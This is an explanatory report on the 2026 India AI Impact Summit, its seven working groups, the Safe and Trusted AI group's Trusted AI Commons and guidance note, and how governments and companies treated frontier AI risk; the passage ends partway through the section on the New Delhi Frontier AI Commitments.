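# The working groups of the India AI Impact Summit and its safe and trusted AI track

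## What were the seven working groups, and how did they work?

The Indian government hosted the India AI Impact Summit, an international conference on artificial intelligence, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. Heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers attended, and governments closed it with a joint non-binding statement, the New Delhi Declaration. Seven thematic working groups, which the organisers called chakras, had prepared the material for that statement over the preceding months. One of them dealt with safe and trusted AI.

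The summit was the fourth in a series, after Bletchley Park in Britain (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024) and Paris (February 2025). Geneva is to host the next in 2027. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) traces how the agenda widened. Bletchley dealt with the existential risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, while the Paris agenda included sustainability, the public interest and access to infrastructure.

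India co-chaired the Paris meeting, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that Delhi would host the next one, according to Sunil Abraham's reference page *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. India already had some experience with this kind of diplomacy, having chaired the council of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body for responsible AI, in 2024 (GPAI, 2024).

Earlier hosts had put "safety" and "action" in their summits' titles. IndiaAI, the government programme that organised the event, explained in the summit's original background note why it preferred "impact". It wrote that governments had produced many principles and resolutions on AI, while computing power, data and skills stayed with a few countries and corporations, and that it wanted to move from political statements to measurable results. Abhishek Agarwal, presenting the plan in Oslo in 2025, spoke of impact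 on people, the planet and economic growth (transcript of IGF's *Open Forum #82 Catalyzing Equitable AI Impact*, 2025). The choice of word shifted attention from what the most powerful models might do to who gets to use AI.

### Sutras, chakras and chairs

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) ran the summit through its national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission. The organisers set three guiding principles, People, Planet and Progress, and called them sutras, a Sanskrit word for threads of guidance. They used "chakras" to mean centres of focused energy.

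The seven groups follow fairly closely from the three principles as IndiaAI described them. People covers skills, inclusion and safe deployment, which became the groups on Human Capital, Inclusion for Social Empowerment, and Safe and Trusted AI. Planet covers the resources AI consumes and its use in research, which became the Resilience and Science groups. Progress covers spreading AI's inputs and benefits, which became the groups on Democratizing AI Resources and on Economic Growth and Social Good. Safety was therefore one part of the People principle, at the same level as job training.

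The working method resembles that of the G20, the forum of large economies that India chaired in 2023. G20 officials negotiate in thematic groups for months, and the leaders then endorse a single text that combines the results. The summit's final declaration reflects this method, with one short section for each group between a preamble and a conclusion (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

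India chaired every group and shared the work with partner countries as co-chairs.

| Working group | Indian chair | Partner countries | Host city and hybrid meeting | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | T. G. Sitharam, former head of the technical education regulator | Philippines, Rwanda | Guwahati, 5–6 January 2026 | Guiding principles for reskilling; playbook on AI workforce development |
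| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Rajesh Aggarwal, Chief Secretary of Maharashtra | Switzerland, Nigeria | Hyderabad, 16 January 2026 | Platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Balaraman Ravindran, IIT Madras | Brazil, Japan | Chennai, 10–11 December 2025 | Trusted AI Commons; guidance note |
| Science | Abhay Karandikar, Department of Science and Technology | Canada, Singapore | Mumbai, 8 January 2026 | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
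| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | Pankaj Agarwal, Ministry of Power | France, United Arab Emirates | Bengaluru, 20 January 2026 | Guiding principles on resilient and efficient AI; infrastructure playbook |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Saurabh Garg, Ministry of Statistics | Egypt, Kenya | Bhubaneswar, 18–19 December 2025 | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Debjani Ghosh, NITI Aayog (the government's policy think tank) | Netherlands, Indonesia | Lucknow, 12 January 2026 | Global AI Impact Commons |

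Seven of the fourteen partners are low- or middle-income countries. Switzerland, which co-chaired the inclusion group, will host the next summit. Neither the United States nor China, where companies build most frontier models, co-chaired a group.

Some entries in the table required choosing between conflicting records. Abraham names Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, as chair of the Science group, but the official page, IndiaAI's *Science Working Group*, lists Karandikar. Aggarwal was secretary of the national department for people with disabilities when he took on the inclusion group, but by the time of the Hyderabad meeting he was Maharashtra's top civil servant, according to AI Spectrum India's *India pushes inclusive AI ahead of Impact Summit 2026*. IndiaAI's *Resilience, Innovation, & Efficiency Working Group* page lists France as the only partner, and the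 table's entry for the Emirates comes from the government's later background note of November 2025.

Cities and dates also shifted. The November note put the economic growth meeting in Kanpur, but the group's official page and *IndiaAI convenes hybrid working group meeting on AI for economic growth* (2026), from co-organiser Elets Technomedia, place it in Lucknow. IndiaAI gave only a tentative span of 16 to 20 January for the Bengaluru meeting. *From Scale to Resilience* (2026), from KIAC, a centre at the institute that hosted the meeting, gives the date as 20 January. The Chennai date is less certain. Abraham gives 10 and 11 December 2025, while Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Chennai* gives 10 January 2026. Both include the 10th, so the Digital India listing may have the wrong month.

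### From consultation to declaration

The process began with public consultations, which drew more than 600 responses from citizens and contributions from more than 500 organisations, according to the government's November 2025 note. The groups then started work in the week of 3 November. Under the note's plan, each group would meet online at least three times and once in hybrid form, with some delegates in an Indian city and the rest joining online.

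The Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting*, for example, invited delegates of the Democratizing AI Resources group to a 90-minute video call on 6 November. Half an hour was for welcomes, an introduction to the summit, and a presentation of the group's priorities and deliverables, and 55 minutes were for open discussion. Delegates also received an issue note, a short paper setting out the problem and three guiding questions: how cooperation could make AI resources cheaper and easier to reach, how countries might pool infrastructure, and what development institutions, technology providers and rich economies could contribute. They had until 13 November to comment in writing.

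Garg, who chaired that group, has described its design as bottom-up. In the podcast *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026), he said its agenda came from consultations, bilateral talks and outreach beyond official channels. The circular only partly supports this. Consultation did come first, but the secretariat brought a drafted paper and a list of deliverables to the opening meeting and gave members one week to send written comments on them. Later drafts may have changed further.

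The hybrid meetings ran from December to 20 January. Most included a public conference as well as a closed session. The Science group met in Mumbai at the research park of IIT Bombay, one of India's leading engineering schools. Scientists, policymakers, technologists and innovators attended, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Conclave on AI for Science Sets the Agenda* (2026).

Digital India's *India's vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey* (2026) reported that the inaugural session on 18 February, the summit's third day, opened with the groups' deliverables. The participants date their declaration to 19 February, and the foreign ministry released it on 21 February. The groups had about fifteen weeks from their first video call to presenting their deliverables, compared with a year for a G20 presidency. That is little time to negotiate anything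 binding, and all their results are voluntary.

(Official pages do not agree even on when the summit took place. The press office announced 16 to 20 February, the circular has 19 and 20, and Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) has 18 and 19. The shorter spans probably refer to the leaders' meetings alone. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives the full run to the 21st.)

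### Who sat in the groups

The working groups' members were governments and international organisations, and the circular for the November meeting invited only these. Invitations went through diplomatic channels. For example, the Embassy of India in Lima posted one for the inclusion group's first meeting, on 17 November, with a request that missions pass it to the relevant ministries.

More than 100 countries in total engaged with the seven groups, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), but a single group could be much smaller. Garg's group had just over 30 countries and several international organisations.

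In the Carnegie Endowment transcript of the podcast, Garg mentions that academic institutions and "knowledge partners" worked alongside the country representatives. Carnegie India, the think tank that produced the podcast, was a knowledge partner to the economic growth group. Such partners could have real influence by supplying research and drafting, but they took part at the organisers' invitation and had no power to endorse or refuse a text.

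Companies and civil society (non-profit and campaigning organisations) could also contribute through the public consultations, expert engagement groups set up alongside the summit, and pre-summit events that the government recognised. These events varied widely. IndiaAI's list for the resilience group includes an October 2025 event at which Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in the city of Visakhapatnam. Those on IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group* page range from a closed London roundtable of about 20 leaders to a coding workshop at a military medical college. Several organisers promised white papers to inform the summit. With such a broad range, the events did more to spread interest in the summit than to get arguments into a negotiated text.

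The fullest account of how outsiders gained access comes from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, academics, investors and rights groups. From March 2025 onwards, it and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi lobbied the Indian government to include civil society and academics. The coalition's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* reports that it ran seven pre-summit events, four of them with government accreditation, and paid for 52 civil society leaders, mostly from developing countries, to travel to Delhi. It also contributed to two of the expert engagement groups, and highlights its part there in shaping companies' voluntary pledges on multilingual AI. Those pledges came from industry, not from a text negotiated by a working group.

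During the summit week, the two organisers held a forum for nearly 300 academics and civil society participants on 16 February. The next day they held a convention for more than 400 people, which the government recognised as an official satellite event. The organisers counted 144 participants from civil society, 46 from government and 37 from industry, so some officials did hear the discussion. But the Global Network Initiative wrote that its forum made space for critical conversations "largely absent from the main Summit proceedings", and that although participation had grown, the ability to shape agendas and outcomes remained a critical gap. These two admissions are more believable than the rest of its account, because an organisation reporting on its own advocacy has reason to present access as a success.

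### What six of the groups produced

The Democratizing AI Resources group produced the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to the inputs of AI development, chiefly computing power, data and models, and for supporting innovation that suits local needs. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, explained in Northeast Herald's *Big Tech, Bigger Diplomacy* that countries with access to these inputs can build systems for their own social and economic conditions. Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organisations as endorsers of the charter, a little over a quarter of the number that endorsed the declaration. The charter does not oblige them to supply anything. It is more modest than the group's issue note, which had raised the idea of treating AI resources as shared global public goods. Garg presents a second outcome,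 a platform called MAITRI, which is meant to connect governments, researchers and institutions to these resources so that each country need not start from nothing.

The Global AI Impact Commons, from the economic growth group, is an online collection of AI projects that have produced measurable benefits for people such as farmers, patients or students. Each entry follows a standard format, listing outcomes, partners and the money, technology and staff that a similar project would need elsewhere. One entry describes Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms. It attributes the system's success partly to modest resource needs and a shared common-law history, which is why the system might transfer to African courts, where a pilot is under way. Singh and colleagues think the Commons could help governments decide what to buy, but they warn that it will decay without permanent staff and funding.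 They also suggest adding projects that failed, which is a good idea because a ministry cannot learn from successes alone how often such projects go wrong. They work at Carnegie India, which contributed to the Commons, and they want it to succeed.

The Human Capital group produced voluntary guiding principles for reskilling workers and a playbook on developing an AI workforce. Both are reference material for governments planning training, vocational education or courses for public officials. In the group's original mandate, IndiaAI had also asked for mechanisms to share the gains from AI-driven productivity broadly across society, and had written openly about job displacement. The declaration's passage on human capital covers skills, education and public awareness, but not job displacement or the sharing of productivity gains.

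The resilience group produced voluntary principles on efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure. The principles favour systems that use less energy, and they support common measures of energy and water use. India signed up to the principles, and its data centres offer an early test of them. Singh and colleagues expect India's data centre capacity to grow from about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 by 2030, in cities already short of water. They also point out that the country's green guidelines for data centres are only advisory.

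*Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes the Science group's network as a collaborative online platform that links academic and industrial researchers who use AI. The inclusion group's result is the least concrete of the six. The declaration refers to the "development" of a platform for exchanging knowledge and practices but doesn't name it.

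Apart from the charter, which has 25 backers of its own, these outputs are endorsed only through the declaration. Its 92 endorsers (90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development) put their names to a single list and did not sign each document separately. They "take note" of the charter, the Impact Commons, the science network, the inclusion platform and the human capital documents. In diplomatic drafting, that phrase acknowledges a text without approving it, so Garg's description of the charter as adopted in the declaration is too strong. The endorsers use the more favorable "recognize" for the resilience principles and for the Safe and Trusted AI group's Trusted AI Commons and guidance note.

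## What did the Safe and Trusted AI group produce?

The Safe and Trusted AI group produced two documents, which IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* page lists separately. One is a framework for the Trusted AI Commons, a shared repository of tools for making AI safe. The other is a guidance note on the issues that a national AI policy should address. *From Dialogue to Deployment* (Kulkarni, 2026) also lists a report on child safety under the same theme, but the group's chair counts only the framework and the guidance note as its deliverables.

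Both follow from the mandate in the summit's background note to spread technical tools for governing AI to all countries. These include tests that measure how often a system makes mistakes and software that monitors it once it is in use. According to Singh and colleagues, countries and companies had agreed at Bletchley that governments would test the next generation of models before release. The Delhi group was thinking mainly of countries that lack the means to test the systems they buy.

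Balaraman Ravindran chaired the group, with Ambassador Garcia of Brazil and Yoichi Iida of Japan as co-chairs. Ravindran heads the department of data science and AI at IIT Madras, an engineering institute in Chennai, and founded its Centre for Responsible AI. He had also led the committee that drafted India's national AI guidelines. In the podcast interview *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he recalled that the three disagreed about mechanisms and wording but never about the substance of the deliverables. All of them thought that regulation should not hold back AI adoption. Their agreement must have helped, since the group had fifteen weeks to do its work. It also means that, by his account, none of the three was pressing for stronger obligations.

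### The Chennai meeting

Ravindran's centre hosted the group's hybrid meeting. IIT Madras (2025) issued its press release on 11 December, the second day, which confirms that the meeting took place in December. Tamil Nadu's industries minister opened the event.

At that point the planned repository was still called the "AI Safety Commons", and the organisers presented the need for it as an open question. The programme, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), lists "need and interest" in such a repository as one of two discussion topics. The other was how developing countries could turn AI governance principles into working rules. Peter Mattson, the founder of MLCommons, gave the keynote on the repository by video link. MLCommons maintains shared benchmarks with funding from leading AI companies, and Ravindran has since cited it as proof that competitors can cooperate on testing.

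By February, the repository's name no longer included "Safety". The contents had hardly changed, since the Chennai programme already listed datasets, benchmarks, tools, best practices and governance protocols. Singh and colleagues point out that the New Delhi Declaration also omits the word "safety", so the name probably changed more because of what governments would sign than because anyone had rethought the project.

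Ravindran interrupted his podcast interviewer to insist that no company had belonged to the working group. Yet the Chennai programme listed speakers from Anthropic, Microsoft, the Indian technology firms Infosys and Wipro, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of frontier AI. (It marked the panels as still to be decided, so some of these people may not have spoken.)

The two facts are compatible because the people from the companies came as outside speakers and, like the knowledge partners, had no vote on the result. The programme also separated the public panels from the closed sessions. Before lunch, a panel debated the repository in the main auditorium while about twenty people discussed governance guidelines behind closed doors in another hall. After lunch, the two topics were swapped. Participants in the closed session on the repository could therefore take up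 what the panel had said, but the outside experts on the governance guidelines spoke only after the closed session on them had ended.

The group also discussed the Commons informally with companies. Ravindran says that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all supported the idea. Their support is useful if they contribute tools, but it did not commit them to anything, since the Commons imposes no duties on anyone.

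### How the Trusted AI Commons should work

The fullest public account of the framework comes from the Centre for Public Policy Research (CPPR), a think tank in Kochi. According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, the framework starts from the observation that countries broadly agree on the principles of responsible AI but struggle to apply them, because they lack mechanisms for doing so and have unequal access to resources, technical support and capable institutions. According to Ravindran, researchers do not yet understand well what safety requires in the Global South, and there are too few datasets and benchmarks for testing whether a frontier model, or a product built on one, is fit for use there.

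The Commons would collect technical resources of several kinds:

- benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing systems
- evaluation tools, the software for running such tests and scoring the answers
- frameworks for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave
- auditing instruments for examining how an organisation built a system and how it uses it
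- methods for reducing bias, for instance when a system serves one language group worse than another

The repository will be open to everyone and "federated", which normally means it links collections held in different places instead of moving everything to one owner. Countries can take what they need and adapt it to their own laws. India will host a small secretariat, an informal steering group will meet twice a year, and networks of volunteers will contribute the material. Compliance is voluntary, and the framework creates no legal liability.

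CPPR suggests that governments such as Nigeria's or Tanzania's could use shared benchmarks to check an AI system for fairness before buying it. Suppose Nigeria's health ministry is considering a chatbot that advises nurses in rural clinics, many of whom work in Hausa. The vendor reports that the chatbot answers 92% of medical questions correctly, but the vendor tested it in English.

The ministry's staff would search the Commons for a benchmark of medical questions in Hausa and a tool to run it. Local doctors might add questions on malaria and other diseases common in the region. The staff would then put the same 500 questions to the chatbot in English and Hausa. In this invented case, it gets 460 right in English, which confirms the vendor's figure, but only 365 in Hausa. With 135 wrong answers in Hausa and 40 in English, a nurse who works in Hausa would receive bad advice more than three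 times as often as one who works in English. The staff would also use a red-teaming framework to test whether the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose when a question contains a false assumption. The ministry could then refuse to buy the chatbot, or write a minimum Hausa score into the contract and repeat the test after each update.

Without the Commons, the ministry would have to find or write the tests itself. Even with it, the ministry needs people who can run the tests, a vendor willing to give access, and the authority to reject a product that fails. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* makes this objection to the group's whole mandate, arguing that technical tools are necessary but that countries also need institutions and laws that give the tools some effect. It recommends building up AI assurance, the work of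 checking systems and vouching for them. The ministry example supports that view, because a low score in Hausa protects people only if someone in the ministry can act on it.

The example also assumes that somebody has written a good medical benchmark in Hausa. If nobody has, a repository can only show that it is missing. Ravindran concedes that governments did not commit enough money for the Commons to develop anything itself, so for now it will collect and publicize other people's work. He hopes that once the repository proves useful, research money will go to the gaps it reveals. This is a reasonable way to start with little money, but the languages and settings with the fewest tests today will have to wait longest for new ones.

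In an interview with Ravindran, Nidhi Singh suggested that companies may hold back safety research that exposes weaknesses in their products, and that governments may not want to help competitors. He answered that companies already pool benchmarks through MLCommons and that industries have long written common standards. This is a good answer for benchmarks, but it is less convincing for red-teaming results, where the most valuable finding is often a working attack that no company would want in an open repository.

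### Filling the repository

The first organised attempt to collect material began at the summit on 17 February, when the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies, held a session on open-source tools for trustworthy AI. Its partners were the UK AI Security Institute, the French developer Mistral AI, the non-profits Mozilla (which is behind the Firefox browser) and ROOST (which builds open-source safety tools), and the summit's organisers. They compared the present situation with the early days of personal computing, when free antivirus software let ordinary people protect their machines. Many tools for assessing AI are still proprietary or need an expert to run them.

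The partners invited developers anywhere to submit open-source tools for measuring and monitoring AI systems by 31 March 2026. Selected tools would go into the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics, where users can also describe how a tool performed in practice, and the submissions would help shape the Commons. Three days after the invitation, ministers of the Global Partnership on AI met in Delhi and named this contribution to the Commons among the partnership's projects, according to GPAI (2026). In return, Ravindran says, the OECD has agreed to feature material from the Commons in its listings.

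The arrangement gives the Commons tools that it could not afford to commission. Ravindran says the OECD's work is broader and has no particular focus on the Global South. To justify a separate repository, the Commons will need material that the OECD's catalogue lacks, such as tests in neglected languages or tools that run on cheap hardware.

In February 2026, the group delivered a plan for the Commons, which governments endorsed before there was anything in the repository to use. The repository was still not open in June, four months after the summit. Ravindran said then that his colleagues had begun gathering resources and that an announcement would come soon.

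India has proposed shared repositories before. *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* (Basu, 2026) compares the AI commons with a collection of digital public services India launched during its G20 presidency and a cybersecurity portal it promotes at the United Nations. Basu argues that such repositories let India act as a leader of the Global South without taking sides in disputes between larger powers. He calls the results so far relatively modest and warns that listing a good practice does not provide the technology or money to carry it out.

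Basu treats the Trusted AI Commons and the collection of AI success stories as a single project, but they are separate. His point about money applies to both. He also warns that a government-backed repository may leave out criticism of the practices it promotes. That warning applies more to the success stories, although the people who select benchmarks for the Commons will also decide which harms a buyer looks for.

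### The guidance note

The second document, a guidance note, identifies the issues a government should consider when it writes an AI policy and leaves the answers to that government. Ravindran insists that it is neither a framework nor a ready-made policy. It covers both regulation and what he calls enablement, meaning the things a country needs before it can use AI, such as trained people and computing power. Many of the countries it is meant for have few AI systems in use, so they have little to regulate yet, and their first decisions are likely to concern skills and infrastructure.

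Ravindran gives two reasons why the note prescribes nothing. Countries differ too much in culture and circumstances for one policy to suit them all. He also says that almost none of the countries that supported the note would have done so if it had been prescriptive, which suggests that the group had little choice. A government can endorse a list of topics without changing any law or budget. But nobody can tell from an endorsement whether a government intends to do anything, and two countries could follow the note faithfully and arrive at opposite rules.

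He also believes that nobody had really produced a guiding document of this kind before. GPAI is developing a similar one, an AI policy toolkit, with countries outside its membership, and governments with small technology ministries may well prefer whichever of the two gives them more detailed help.

### Who endorsed the two documents

Published accounts of the endorsements differ. Kulkarni reports that 22 countries endorsed the guidance note, and Singh and Ravindran give the same figure. CPPR reports that 22 countries and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, had endorsed the Commons as of February 2026. It names Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom among them and says the United States was absent.

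Both counts could be right. The two documents may have separate lists of supporters of the same length, or governments may have endorsed them together as a package. The wording of the declaration suggests a package. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the endorsers recognise the Commons "as well as its voluntary guidance note", as though the note belonged to the Commons. The number 22 is weak evidence either way, because Kulkarni also gives it for the charter on AI resources and for the resilience group's principles. These figures also show that the charter was not the only document with its own backers, beyond the declaration's 92. It is still unclear which governments endorsed which of the group's two texts.

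On either reading, about a quarter of the declaration's endorsers gave the group's work separate support. The United States accepted the declaration, including its sentence on the Commons, but is not on CPPR's list. Its absence has no legal effect on a voluntary repository, but it could matter in practice, because the American government has its own centre for testing AI models and the Commons would benefit from that centre's methods.

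### What came from India's own guidelines

The guidance note began as an Indian draft. Ravindran says that the base text borrowed principles from the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which his committee had written and the government published in November, and that the working group then revised the text over several rounds. He denies that the note was a copy, saying the group wanted to discuss specific issues rather than another set of principles. He suggests seeing the Indian guidelines as one example of how a country might turn the note into national policy, although India wrote the guidelines before the note.

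The guidelines' subtitle, "Enabling Safe and Trusted AI Innovation", is close to the working group's name. Their preface presents AI as a means of making India a developed country by 2047. The guidelines are based on seven principles, also called sutras (separate from the summit's three), and on an approach that the Press Information Bureau describes as "techno-legal". This means building legal requirements into the technology itself, for example by designing a system that cannot release personal data without a record of consent.

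Ravindran says the technology for this is not ready. The guidelines therefore also rely on self-regulation, voluntary commitments and incident reporting, in which organisations report AI failures to a central body so that others can learn from them. The working group's note includes parts of this wider system, along with the emphasis on training and computing power.

The Indian document goes further than the note by including institutions and a timetable. Republic World's *India AI Governance Guidelines Issued for Safe, Responsible AI Use Across Sectors* describes an action plan with short-, medium- and long-term steps. These include a framework for risks specific to India, rules on who is liable for harm, and "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test new products under supervision and relaxed rules. However, Basu finds that the guidelines give little detail, and notes that ministries,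 companies and civil society groups in India still disagree about how much to regulate.

An AI Governance Group, a committee of technology and policy experts, and the IndiaAI Safety Institute are to coordinate national policy, risk assessment and technical safety standards. MeitY set up the institute, which handles the technical side, in 2025 as a network of universities and research centres that study risks and develop testing methods. That makes it an obvious source of material for the Commons. India dropped the word "safety" from the name of the Commons but kept it for the institute, whereas Britain and the United States both removed it from the names of their institutes in 2025. Singh and colleagues report that such institutes now test AI systems for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats.

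India does legislate when it wants to address a particular harm. Amendments to its information technology rules that took effect in February 2026 require online platforms to label AI-generated audio, images and video. Neither of the working group's documents contains this kind of obligation.

### A research network outside the official results

Ravindran also helped found the Global South Research Network for Trustworthy AI, which launched at the summit. It brings together research institutes and civil society organisations that work on AI trust and safety, mainly in developing countries. No government backs it, and it is not an official deliverable of the summit, although Ravindran says it has the IndiaAI Mission's blessing.

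The network's members could write some of the tests the Commons lacks, instead of waiting for someone to submit them. They are closer than most AI companies to the clinics, schools and languages those tests would cover. They would need funding to do this, and in June 2026 Ravindran said only that "we will see how it shapes up".

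## What did governments and companies agree about frontier AI?

The Trusted AI Commons and the guidance note are meant for governments that buy and use AI, and neither restricts the companies that build the most capable models. The New Delhi declaration, which governments endorsed, and the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which companies signed, could have restricted them. Both had predecessors that dealt directly with frontier risk, the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

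### The promises made at Bletchley and Seoul

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on frontier AI. According to Sunil Abraham's summary, they described the risks as "potentially catastrophic" and focused their cooperation on reducing risk and testing models.

In Seoul in May 2024, companies made more specific promises in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later grew to 20. Each promised to decide in advance what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and to test its models before and after release. For example, a company might decide that none of its models may give an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon. If tests show that a new model gives such help,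 the company adds safeguards and tests again. If the safeguards do not reduce the risk enough, it must not deploy the model.

The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its maker's safeguards.

The weakness of the Seoul pledges is that each company sets its own threshold and judges its own results. A commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, was inclined to call the pledges about the best one could hope for, but complained that people paid almost no attention to what the companies' safety policies said or whether the companies followed them.

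### How governments worded the declaration

The working group was called Safe and Trusted AI, but the matching section of the New Delhi Declaration is titled "Secure and Trusted AI". The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs includes the word "voluntary" ten times but never "safety", "risk", "harm" or "frontier".

The endorsers come closest to addressing frontier risk in half a sentence, where they note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They then recognise the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They also "recognize" the Trusted AI Commons rather than just taking note of it, although they recognise only its "development".

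"Security" can mean protecting an AI system from hackers, or protecting people from someone who uses AI to attack them. The phrase "security in AI systems" suggests the first. Neither meaning clearly covers a model that its developers can no longer control. The word's breadth makes agreement easier, because a government worried about biological weapons and one worried about stolen data can both accept it. But its breadth also means the endorsers have not agreed that any particular danger exists. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an AFP news agency report, links the declaration's cautious tone to misinformation, surveillance and new pathogens, none of which the declaration mentions.

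Two published word counts show that the summit declarations mentioned safety less over time. Singh and colleagues found 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. Abraham counted "safety" and "safe" in the same four documents and got 82, 38, 6 and 0. The Bletchley and Seoul figures differ widely because the two counts cover different terms. Abraham's table is unreliable for New Delhi, since it gives zero for "open" when the declaration refers to "open-source AI applications".

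The absence of "safety" is unlikely to be an accident, because the section is based on the work of a group with "Safe" in its name. But a word count can't show who objected to the word, or whether governments have become less concerned about safety. Britain and the United States still run institutes that test models for dangerous capabilities. A declaration could also mention safety throughout without requiring anything.

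Governments had settled the declaration's wording on secure and trusted AI before the summit began. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that the Council's secretariat sent to national delegations on 10 February, the week before the Delhi summit, and its section on secure and trusted AI is identical to the final one. The secretariat labelled the draft "revised", so the change from "safe" to "secure" may date from an earlier round of negotiation.

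### Who endorsed it

On 20 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected at least 70 signatories to the New Delhi Declaration, according to Perrigo's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026). The government then delayed publication by a day to collect more. When the declaration came out on 21 February, AFP counted 86 signatory countries, while Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) listed 88 countries and international organisations. The figures agree if the 88 included the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD).

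More governments joined over the following days, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, printed that figure in March. The foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries, including the EU and IFAD. Singh and colleagues report 92 countries plus these two organisations, which counts them twice.

The 2025 Paris statement had the support of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The list of New Delhi endorsers is one and a half times as long and politically much more diverse. It includes all the G7 countries, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. China endorsed the text even though it was almost absent from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year.

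Thirteen of the 14 partner countries endorsed the declaration. Nigeria is not on the list, although it co-chaired the inclusion group and reportedly supports the Trusted AI Commons.

### Why the United States could sign

The United States had refused to sign the statement in Paris, where its vice president criticised European regulation as excessive. Britain also refused. Its government said the statement was unclear about global governance and did not go far enough on national security.

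Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, led the American delegation in Delhi. He said on 20 February, "We totally reject global governance of AI," but the United States was on the list of endorsers a day later.

These positions are compatible if "global governance" means international rules or an international body with authority over American companies. The declaration creates neither. It sets no limits on models and requires no reports, and its endorsers promise to respect national sovereignty. They also favor industry-led measures and innovation-friendly policy, which is close to what the American government was already asking for.

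The New Delhi Declaration also avoids the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which were in the title of the Paris text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence*. The section based on the inclusion group's work is headed "Access for Social Empowerment". The draft does not record who wanted these changes, but they removed words that the American government had declined to endorse a year earlier.

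The United States had commercial and diplomatic reasons to sign as well. Kratsios told other countries that sovereignty over AI did not require them to build everything themselves, and offered them American technology as a base. A declaration in favour of wider access to AI suited the United States because it wanted to export the technology. On 20 February, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, and the two governments signed a separate declaration promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Refusing to sign the summit's main declaration the next day would have embarrassed India for little gain.

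The American position has not softened since. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes an international meeting later in 2026 where the United States took part only at working level and its representative stressed adoption and economic growth. At home, however, the administration has asked companies for safety promises. In September, six developers signed a White House plan based on independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That plan is voluntary too, but the administration negotiated it directly with them.

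### What the companies promised in New Delhi

Vaishnaw announced the two New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments on 19 February. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* gives their titles as "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage" and "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations".

Under the first commitment, companies will publish statistics on how people use their systems, based on anonymised and aggregated data. They can do this themselves or through international collaborations, as Kumar explains in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (2026). The deadline is the next summit, according to The Asia Group's *India's AI trajectory from consensus to capability* (2026).

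Suppose a developer sorts a million conversations from Kenya by task and finds that the share about bookkeeping has risen from 2% to 6% in a year. Publishing that figure would not reveal anyone's conversation, and it would give Kenya's labour ministry a reason to review what trainee bookkeepers learn. The ministry would still not know whether AI was helping bookkeepers or replacing them. It would also need figures from other developers, because the data would leave out people who use rival products.

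Ravindran considers this measurement part of safety. In a discussion with Singh about how the commitments relate to frontier risk, he said that nobody can know which problems to worry about without measuring something. He counts job displacement among these problems. He sees a safety issue when an employer hands a whole role over to AI, because he does not think AI is ready to act independently.

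This is a good reason to want the data, but usage statistics are poorly suited to detecting frontier risk. If ten people in a million ask for help with a weapon, their requests barely change the aggregate figures. A model can also have a dangerous ability before anyone has used it, which is why the Seoul signatories promised to test for such abilities before release.

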